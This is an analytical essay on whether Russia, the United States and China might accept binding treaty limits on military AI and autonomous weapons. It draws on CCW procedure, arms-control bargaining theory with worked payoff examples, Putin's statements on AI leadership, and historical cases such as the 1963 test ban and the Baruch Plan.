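# Can Russia and other reluctant great powers be brought into binding limits on military AI?

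## What a binding limit is, and when a strong state accepts one

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces put to military tasks, from choosing targets and guiding drones to planning and command. An autonomous weapon is something narrower: a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 without producing a treaty. In November 2026 they failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate one, a failure that Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) put down to American and Russian opposition. (A mandate is the decision that tells a negotiating body what it may work on, with what aim and by when.)

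Some of the governments that resist binding limits on military AI also say that leadership in AI brings dominance. The best-known example is Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world. Limits that only weaker states accept would not restrain the armed forces that people worry about most, so the effect of any limit depends largely on whether Russia above all, but also the United States and China, would ever accept it as law. Great powers have occasionally accepted legal limits on weapons they cared about, though some later cheated or withdrew.

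### Treaties, promises and exits

A binding limit is a restriction that a state accepts as a duty under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty. Signing comes first and commits a government to little. The full duty starts only when the state ratifies, which means formally declaring its consent after whatever approval its constitution requires. A state can go decades without ratifying a treaty it has signed. Egypt, Sudan and Viet Nam signed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place, in April 1981, and Nigeria signed in January 1982. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, still showed all four as signatories only in March 2025.

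A political commitment is a public promise that creates no legal duty. For example, according to UNODA, the expert group on autonomous weapons adopted eleven principles in 2018 and 2019 to guide its work. A state that ignored them would be criticized but would not breach a treaty by doing so, though it would still be bound by the existing laws of war, which the principles reaffirm.

A binding limit need not be permanent, since arms treaties commonly let a party withdraw after giving notice. Under Article 9 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980), withdrawal takes effect one year after notice, but a party at war at that point must keep observing the rules until the conflict ends. If Russia gave notice today and the fighting in Ukraine outlasted the year, Russia would still be bound by every CCW rule it had accepted.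 Other treaties have proved easier to leave. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three that states have abandoned, on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. In February 2023, Russia also suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, its nuclear treaty with the United States. No police force enforces these treaties. When a great power breaks one, the other parties can protest, impose sanctions, build up their own arms or leave.

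Limits also differ in what they cover. A limit on possession caps or bans the weapon itself. A limit on use lets a state keep the weapon but forbids certain acts with it, such as attacking civilians with firebombs. A limit on development restricts research and testing before a weapon exists. Verifying each kind takes different evidence. Inspectors can count missiles in peacetime, but a breach of a limit on use happens during a war, and forbidden research may happen in a building that looks like any other.

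### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework whose articles cover joining, leaving and amending it, while separate protocols contain the restrictions. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. By March 2025 the convention had 128 parties, including Russia, China and the United States.

| Protocol | Subject | What its parties accept | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
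| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | No use | 121 |
| II, as amended in 1996 | Mines and booby traps | Limits on use and transfer | 107 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | No use against civilians | 117 |
| IV | Blinding lasers | No use, no transfer | 111 |
| V | Unexploded munitions | Clearance and protection of civilians | 99 |

These rules mostly cover use, with transfer added in two places, and the 1980 convention has no article on inspection. Under Article 7, a state that accepts a protocol is not bound by it toward an enemy that stays outside, unless that enemy accepts and applies the same rules. This should reassure a nervous government, because joining a protocol on autonomous weapons on these terms would not bind it against a rival that refused the rules.

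Getting a new protocol is the hard part. Any party may propose one, and a majority of the parties (at least eighteen) can have a conference called. The conference then works by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no party objects, so each party has a veto. The 1980 text does not contain the word "consensus". Article 8 provides only that a conference "may agree" on new protocols and adopt them in the same manner as the convention, which delegates adopted without a vote in 1980. Other bodies have a firmer basis for the same practice. For example, UNODA (2026) notes that the UN General Assembly explicitly instructed the body that became the Conference on Disarmament to work by consensus.

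States can veto procedural decisions and mandates as well as treaties. In November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the role of observers, so the whole meeting was held informally, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported in *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). The veto also affects how mandates are worded. In 2021 the parties told their experts to elaborate "possible measures", which, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, specialists did not regard as a mandate for substantive work on a binding text. The 2026 agenda, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), went a little further by referring to "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging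 its nature". That wording survived because it allowed for either a treaty or a declaration.

### Why rivals who would both gain may still not agree

A reluctant state can use the consensus rule to block a limit, but the rule does not explain why the state is reluctant. Its reluctance is odd, because all sides would save money and run fewer risks under a limit that everybody kept.

Part of the explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Two governments that want only to keep what they have can therefore end up arming against each other, each seeing the other's precautions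 as a threat.

Jervis described the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state does best if it arms while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both arm, and worst if it alone holds back. In a single round the rational move is to arm. Over many rounds restraint can survive, and it becomes more likely as the gains from mutual restraint grow and the gains from cheating shrink. In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of being the one who held back. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. On that reasoning, a country with a secure nuclear arsenal has room to take risks with lesser weapons, though this would do little to reassure a general who is losing ground to better drones.

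The dilemma also eases when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones, since a state can then protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Diplomats between the world wars tried at length to draw this line. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought it hopeless, because the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Jervis was less pessimistic, but he did not think every arms race was a misunderstanding. British leaders in the 1930s, with 1914 in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, and Jervis judged that this policy helped to destroy Europe. Any offer to Moscow involves the same uncertainty, because reassurance works on a government that arms out of fear but may well encourage one that arms for conquest.

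Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that before two states can worry about cheating, they have to settle which limit to adopt, and there are always many candidates. Two versions of a treaty may both be better for each side than no treaty, but one may favour the first state and the other the second. Each state then holds out for the version it prefers. Holding out has a cost every year, mainly spending on weapons that a treaty would have made unnecessary. A state that outlasts the other gains the yearly difference between its preferred version and the other one, x − y, over the whole life of the treaty. Fearon writes this total as (x − y)/r, where r is the rate at which a state discounts the future. A low r means that the state cares about later years and expects the treaty to survive into them.

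The result conflicts with the usual advice. A long future makes a treaty easier to enforce, because a state that cheats forfeits many years of benefits, but it also makes each side bargain harder, because more is at stake. In the version of the model where the two sides hold out, the chance that either gives way at any moment is proportional to r, so halving r doubles the expected length of the standoff. By this logic, a limit on military AI that everyone expected to last for decades would be worth a long fight over definitions and exemptions.

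Fearon's main historical evidence is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that Washington should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the United States was ahead and would gain by waiting. A state that shows it wants a deal also invites larger demands. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that if an American government looked too eager today, Moscow might want concessions over Ukraine in return, and that some Russian officials would rather hold arms control back as a bargaining chip.

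Fearon does mention that when many states negotiate, the risk that the others will make a deal without it discourages a state from holding out. The CCW's consensus rule removes that risk as long as the talks stay inside the CCW. Even outside the CCW, the risk is a weak deterrent to a state if the deal would mean little without it, and for military AI this is fairly true of the great powers.

### The price of being inspected

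Two rivals that agree on terms may still fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this fear alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse to sign, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspection good enough to expose cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival can use, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. Fearon quotes an exchange in which the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, and Khrushchev replied that nobody can stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese.

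In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible only if detection is likely enough to deter cheating. Inspection also must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more cleverly, than keep the deal. If a state can check compliance with its own satellites and sensors (called "national technical means" in treaties) and its spies, a deal is possible without inspectors. If it can't, a deal needs inspectors, and comes about only if they would learn little beyond whether the other side is complying. If inspection revealed nothing else, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting the weapon.

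Some invented numbers make the squeeze visible. Let two rivals get 3 each if both limit a weapon and 2 each if both arm. A state that cheats gets 4 if the other side fails to notice, and 2 if the other side notices and arms in reply. Write p for the chance of detection. Cheating then pays 4(1 − p) + 2p on average, or 4 − 2p, while complying pays 3. Complying is at least as good when

3 ≥ 4 − 2p, that is, p ≥ 0.5.

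Now add the cost of inspection. Let the inspected state lose kp in exposed secrets, so that more thorough inspection costs more, and k measures how sensitive the surroundings are. The state loses this amount whether it complies or cheats, so the first condition stays as it was. But the deal as a whole must still be worth at least as much as an open arms race:

3 − kp ≥ 2.

At p = 0.5 the loss is k/2. If k exceeds 2, no deal is possible, because states gain by cheating if there is less inspection than this, and members lose more from the treaty than they gain if there is more.

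The numbers are illustrative, and only the direction of the effects matters. If undetected cheating were worth 6 instead of 4, p would have to reach 0.75, and the largest tolerable k would fall from 2 to about 1.3. Satellites would raise the tolerable k. If they gave a 0.4 chance of detection without exposing any secrets, and inspectors had to supply only the last 0.1, a deal could survive a k as high as 10.

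Features of the weapon, the site and the government can make k large in practice. Inspectors need more access when the weapon is small, when a state can produce it quickly and in many places, or when it resembles civilian goods. Access is riskier to grant when the same building holds other secrets and when the government is closed. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are huge and look like nothing else, with cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds that governments do not want a military limit to block valuable civilian uses of the same technology, a concern that clearly applies to AI.

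Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States could be sure that Iraq had given up its forbidden weapons only if inspectors entered Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioned the office that hid the weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and Washington was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed these inspections, although it had suspended the programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, since a battleship took years to build in full view of foreign spies. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could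 watch from outside, and inspectors were allowed in only where negotiators had found ways to protect other secrets.

These three races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial part of the failures. They also chose the settings for variety, so the three are not a random sample. The Iraqi case depends on a particular reading of Saddam's motives. An older explanation is that he was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons in order to deter Iran, but Coe and Vaynman reply that later research found no evidence for this.

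Fearon's account of the Cold War is a bigger problem for Coe and Vaynman. He accepts that the difficulty of monitoring blocked some serious bargaining before satellites. But he also cites historians who found that many American officials in the 1950s preferred a build-up to any treaty they could imagine getting, and he notes that when the military later objected to a missile agreement on monitoring grounds, it was often hiding its dislike of the terms. Coe and Vaynman answer such arguments by saying that even a government bent on superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by treaty. That works only if the weaker side will sign an unequal treaty, and the weaker side has every reason to hold out too. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, also finds that policymakers have used arms control to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability, often in the same negotiation. The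 trade-off probably determines which weapons two willing rivals can limit, and explains less about when a rival becomes willing.

American sceptics question another assumption, that someone will punish violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) holds that hostile states do not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. That reluctance can be added to the example by supposing that detection leads to a response only with probability q. Complying is then at least as good as cheating when pq ≥ 0.5, so if q is below one half, even perfect inspection fails to deter cheating.

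Domestic politics may matter more than it does in any of these models. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarises a later book by one of the two scholars who described the trade-off, which argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement between enemies possible. If that is right, an offer that one Russian government refuses might interest the next, even if the technology has not changed.

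Past negotiations can help us judge these explanations if we ask the same questions about each negotiation. Was the reluctant state ahead or behind in the weapon at issue? A leader may expect better terms later, as Dulles did, while a state that is behind may see any freeze as a way to keep it behind. If the state eventually agreed, was it because of a shift in the military balance, the cost of the race, a new leader, or a better offer? Could the other side check compliance, and what sensitive information would the checks have exposed? How long did the limit last once the state had accepted it?

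## Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world

Commentators often cite one sentence by Vladimir Putin as proof that Russia will never accept limits on military AI: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..." He said it on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, in a televised lesson for schoolchildren in Yaroslavl. He had just told them that AI was the future of all humankind and brought colossal opportunities along with threats that were hard to predict. Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted the sentence almost nine years later in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*.

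People who quote Putin's claim usually leave out what he said next. He said that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to hold a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it shares its nuclear technology. The Associated Press also reported his prediction that drones would fight future wars, and that a side that lost its drones to the enemy's would have to surrender.

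With these parts restored, the remark looks more like a complaint about someone else's lead than a plan for conquest. But the promise to share was modest, since it applied only if Russia came first, and Russia shares nuclear technology by exporting power stations, not warheads. The prediction about drones probably matters more for treaties than the famous sentence, because a president who expects drones to decide wars has a clear reason not to limit them.

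Putin has continued to worry about an AI monopoly. In November 2023, he warned that the West must not be allowed to have one and promised a much more ambitious Russian strategy, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). Two years later, he told another audience that generative AI was becoming "key, strategic" and that countries as well as companies were competing for their own language models, according to TASS's *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*.

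### The speech of 26 November 2026

Five days after the Geneva talks ended, Putin spoke at AI Journey, the annual conference of Sber, a state-controlled bank that is also one of Russia's main AI developers. He attends every year, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026), and this time he appeared with Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev.

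Russian outlets disagreed about whether Putin still believed that the leader in AI would rule the world. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026) reported that he had warned that the leading countries in AI would become masters of the world. It paraphrased the warning, and on this point quoted only his reminder that he had spoken of it "10 years ago" (it was nine). RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026) reported that he had revised the claim and now held that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, because people and autonomous systems also have to work together.

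Putin most likely recalled the old line and then qualified it. Both accounts are consistent with his recalling it, but RBC's is more specific. RBC's account also matches a passage that Rutkovskaya (2026) quotes directly in *Путин*, where he said that practically everyone would have to learn to cooperate with autonomous systems. By this he meant giving AI difficult and original tasks rather than blindly handing decisions over to it. His qualification therefore seems to be about skills, since a country could own the best model and still lose its advantage if its people used it badly.

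That reduces the value of a lead in models but not the value of military AI. A country with weaker models but an army with years of drone practice might find the revised view encouraging.

Putin spoke about military use only in general terms. He said AI could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, for creation or for harm, "including in the military sphere". The headline of RIA Novosti's *ИИ может стать еще более мощным оружием в руках человека, заявил Путин* (2026) changed "tool" to "weapon" (the Russian words differ by one letter), which makes the passage sound more warlike than it was. Putin connected the danger to AI's growing autonomy. RIA Novosti's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026) quotes him as saying that models that only answered questions a couple of years ago now serve as the brains of agents that plan work and correct their own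 mistakes. In the passage on military harm, he gave a warning but did not propose a limit.

Infox reported that Putin feared somebody abroad might press a button and make everything in Russia stop working, and that he insisted nobody must ever use AI against the country. His remedy was domestic. Shilova (2026), in *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное*, reported that he proposed updating the national AI strategy to run to 2036 and set out priorities for adopting Russian-made models. A government can use its own models and data centres to address the fear of a foreign shutdown without a treaty.

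Putin's other statements that autumn were mixed. On 1 October, at the Valdai discussion club, he said nobody could stop technical progress but people had to understand its consequences, including in the military sphere, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026). RT's *Путин* (2026) reported him saying the same day that the world must work out rules for using AI in good time. Seven weeks later, Russia helped block a negotiating mandate in Geneva.

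While the Geneva meeting was still under way, Putin met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said afterwards that the three had discussed the threats from AI (AiF, *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). At the same press conference he claimed that Russia had a global advantage in AI (RT, *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, 2026). On 1 December he told an investment forum that keeping AI within a single corporation was practically impossible (Life.ru, *Путин*, 2026). He was talking about companies, but if the same were true of countries, no country could rule the world by leading in AI.

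Anyone who wants to show that Putin favours rules, or that he opposes them, can find a quotation from these two months.

### Washington and Beijing

American officials have been blunter. Trump signed an executive order on 23 January 2025 that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the armed forces to speed up "military AI dominance". In his memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

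These are instructions to agencies, backed by projects and budgets, so they are better evidence of what the United States will do than a school lesson is of what Russia will do. They also make Putin's sentence look fairly ordinary. If believing in AI dominance disqualified a government as a treaty partner, the United States would be disqualified before Russia.

Chinese leaders generally avoid the word "dominance" when they address foreigners. In 2021 China told the CCW that major powers should not seek absolute military advantage through AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But in its October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party called for seizing the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications and for greater use of intelligent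 systems in the armed forces.

Li's warning is similar to Putin's complaint about monopoly, and both came from governments with less access to advanced chips than the United States had. A government gives up little by denouncing a monopoly that another country is more likely to get.

### If a government believed the claim

Suppose that a government really did think the leader in AI would rule the world. The earlier example of two rivals shows what would change. Each got 3 if both kept a limit and 2 if both armed, and a state that cheated got 4 if nobody noticed and 2 if somebody did. With world domination as the prize, undetected cheating ought to pay more. Let it pay 7. If p is the chance of detection, cheating now pays on average

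7(1 − p) + 2p = 7 − 5p.

Complying pays 3, so it is at least as good when

3 ≥ 7 − 5p, that is, p ≥ 0.8.

The old threshold was 0.5. Inspection still costs kp in exposed secrets, so the limit is worth at least as much as an arms race only when

3 − 0.8k ≥ 2, that is, k ≤ 1.25.

When cheating yielded 4, the largest tolerable k was 2, so the two rivals could have reached a deal over a weapon with k = 1.5, but now they cannot.

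The damage levels off as the value of undetected cheating, w, rises. The required detection is (w − 3)/(w − 2), and the largest tolerable k is its reciprocal. Raising w from 4 to 7 lowers the tolerable k by 0.75, while raising w from 7 to 1,000 lowers k by less than another 0.25. In this model, a government that already thinks AI is very valuable does not become much harder to deal with when it starts to think AI is everything.

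The example assumes, however, that a state that catches its rival cheating can still catch up. A lead that let someone rule the world might be impossible to reverse. If the cheat's remaining head start makes being caught worth 2.5 instead of 2, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises to about 0.89. If being caught is still worth more than 3, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

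The belief also gives governments a reason to fear the race, which I think people who quote Putin tend to miss. If the winner rules the world, a government that is unsure of winning risks living under its rival. Suppose that an open arms race is now worth only 1 to each side, and that a cheat who gets caught also gets 1. The required probability of detection is then two thirds, and the rivals can tolerate a k as high as 3.

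| What the rivals believe | Detection needed | Largest tolerable k |
|---|---|---|
| Original example: secret cheating pays 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Secret cheating pays 7 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Secret cheating pays 7, and a caught cheat keeps part of the lead | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| Secret cheating pays 7, but an open race is worth only 1 | 0.67 | 3 |

The prize in the last row is as large as in the second, yet a deal is easier than in the original example. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They say the assumptions that would lead the United States to race for it also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, so both sides should prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. The numbers here are invented, and the claim that AI is decisive doesn't establish which row applies,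 because that depends on how confident each government is of winning.

### How much a speech can reveal

A negotiator can learn little about Putin's intentions from his claim that the leader in AI will rule the world, because he could have made it as easily if he were insincere. The claim would have suited a president who meant to put AI ahead of everything else, one who wanted pupils to study mathematics, or one who wanted Washington to take Russia seriously.

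A costly signal is a statement or act that would be damaging to make if it were insincere. Fearon, whose model of bargaining explained why rivals hold out for better terms, had earlier argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers politically at home, so foreigners can take the threat more seriously. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two ways to send such signals. A leader can tie his hands, by accepting a loss that he will suffer only if he fails to follow through, or sink costs, by taking a loss now whatever happens later, as when he mobilises troops. In Fearon's model leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this brings a higher risk of war because they then find it hard to retreat.

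Putin's remark did little to prevent him from accepting limits on military AI. He threatened nothing and promised nothing that a treaty would contradict, and he could present a limit as a way to prevent the monopoly he had warned about. Domestic audiences also have little power to punish him for changing position. Jessica Weeks, in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), found that many autocrats can send credible signals because powerful colleagues can remove them, but that rulers who personally control those colleagues are an exception. Even in democracies, leaders may lose little public support by backing down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), concluded from past crises that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency.

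A state's spending on AI is better evidence of how much it values the technology than its leader's statements are, because money spent on AI can't be spent on anything else. But a state that spends heavily on AI might still accept a limit that also binds its rivals, since governments have spent heavily on weapons and then negotiated over them.

A signal that a state would keep a limit is credible only if sending it does less harm to an honest government than to one that plans to cheat. Suppose any government gains 2 if its rival believes it will comply, and it can open a drone factory to foreign visitors as proof. If the visit exposes secrets worth 1 to an honest government and 3 to a cheat, the honest one gains by opening the factory and the cheat loses. Both can call for rules without giving anything up, so both will do it, which is why other governments could learn so little from Putin's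 call at Valdai. An honest government with many other secrets in the factory would also refuse the visit, so a refusal does not prove bad faith.

Putin's public statements can be useful evidence of his aims. In July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and seven months later he invaded Ukraine. Readers who dismissed the essay as talk misjudged him. The troops he massed near the border were stronger evidence that he might attack, but the essay gave a fair idea of what he wanted.

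### Khrushchev's missiles and the test ban

Nikita Khrushchev made much more specific claims about missiles than Putin has made about AI, and they were exaggerated. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In November 1959, he said that a single plant had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. The Soviet Union then had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could say such things when the country had two or three, and Khrushchev replying that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

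In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966), Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush described the boasts as deliberate deception by a weaker state that hoped to make political gains, especially over Berlin, from a force it had not built. Many Americans believed in a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. A month later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

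Despite these boasts, Khrushchev agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Talks on a complete ban had begun in 1958 but stalled over inspections, which were needed because underground explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes. Moscow offered two or three inspections a year on its territory, and Washington had lowered its demand to seven. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed leaving out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators then agreed in less than two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory. In terms of the example, this version of the ban had a k close to zero.

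Khrushchev's speeches in 1959 suggested that he was ahead when he was behind, and they gave no hint that he would accept a legal limit on nuclear testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the chance of a ban without inspectors probably had far more to do with that decision than his rhetoric did. Similarly, Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire four years before he signed a missile treaty with it.

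The 1963 test ban did not limit the missiles Khrushchev had boasted about, though. Both countries kept testing underground, and they carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The equivalent today might be Russia signing a narrow rule, such as one keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, that doesn't restrict drones. Khrushchev's is also a single case, and I chose it knowing that a treaty followed.

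### How talk of a race affects rivals and budgets

Khrushchev's boasts did affect the United States, where fear of a missile gap helped to justify a build-up that continued after the gap turned out to be imaginary. The Americans eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the boasts, since the air force had its own reasons to want missiles and had asked for more than it got.

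Putin's sentence also drew attention abroad. Three days after the school lesson, Elon Musk wrote that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, quoted the sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* as a sign of Russia's intentions, but left out what he said about monopoly.

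In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes other countries feel insecure and makes it harder to discuss shared risks or take time over safety. They also warned about the race itself and about what a winner might do with the power. They were describing risks at an early stage, and did not measure whether any government had changed its plans because of a speech.

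*Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. The number that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all the articles fell. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race by the usual definitions, though he worried that armed forces would rush systems into use without enough testing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of China racing for the decisive lead that many Americans thought it wanted, and that acting on that belief could start such a race.

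Critics reply that the contest is real and the rhetoric only describes it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that democracies had to get it first. On this view, gentler language would change nothing in Beijing or Moscow and might slow the side that used it. The disagreement is mostly about how large a lead in AI could become, which researchers can't determine by studying rhetoric.

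At least for Russia, I find it easier to believe that such claims affect domestic spending than that they affect rivals. In 2023 Putin warned of a Western monopoly and promised a more ambitious strategy in the same speech. In 2026 he warned of a foreign off-switch and proposed an updated strategy, and Kommersant's headlines that evening included his instruction to develop nuclear power plants for AI. A speech that makes AI sound decisive is useful to a president who wants ministries and state companies to pay for it, whether or not he expects to win.

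### The interest of a state that is behind

Russia probably can't win the AI race. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) blames the concentration of power in a small circle, which he says always leads to technological stagnation. That is hard to reconcile with the global advantage Putin claimed in Shenzhen. Putin's claim somewhat resembles Khrushchev's exaggerated boast that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages.

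A state in this position has a motive to restrain the leader. Suppose a limit is still worth 3 to each side, but the stronger state expects 3.5 from an open race and the weaker one expects 0.5. The weaker state should be willing to reveal a lot to get the limit. The stronger state prefers the race, so it will refuse the limit even if inspection is perfect and reveals nothing else. On these numbers, Putin's claim implies that Moscow should be asking for a treaty and Washington should be turning it down.

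The United States has behaved roughly as this predicts, but Russia has not. One reason may be that Russia is weak in large AI models, while the Geneva talks are about weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict the drones that Russia is using in Ukraine but not the models of American and Chinese companies, so it would not affect the monopoly that Putin has complained about since 2017.

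A limit on the most powerful models would fit Putin's complaint better. But a simple freeze would keep Russia behind while it lasted, so Moscow would have reason to demand access to the technology, which Putin promised to share if Russia came first. The Americans would then have to give up part of their lead before they could be sure Russia was complying.

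## The Baruch Plan of 1946, an offer to a state that was behind

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, refused the terms. Russia is in roughly the same position on AI today, as a great power considering limits on a technology in which its rival leads.

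In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created a month later. Its mandate covered the removal of atomic weapons from national arsenals and safeguards against cheating. The commission was to work in stages, each building enough confidence for the next. The mandate did not set the order of disarmament and safeguards, and the negotiators never agreed on which should come first.

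### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American plan began as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which the State Department released in March. People usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led the expert consultants. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, drafted most of it.

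The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, since a government could divert fuel from power stations to bombs. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Governments would keep their power stations and most research. This would have simplified verification, because any dangerous plant in national hands would have been a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no power would be left with nothing if the system collapsed.

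Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan relied on a speculative technical fix called denaturing, which meant mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never worked well enough to separate peaceful uses from military ones.

The United States would release its secrets in stages and hand over its bombs at the end. The consultants set no date for it to stop making new ones.

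### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and changed the plan. His speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, with no great-power veto. He also made explicit that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

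Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons first, and committees would work on controls. He told reporters that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
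| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Checking | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest | A committee studies how to prevent harmful use |
| Punishment | No veto for violators | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

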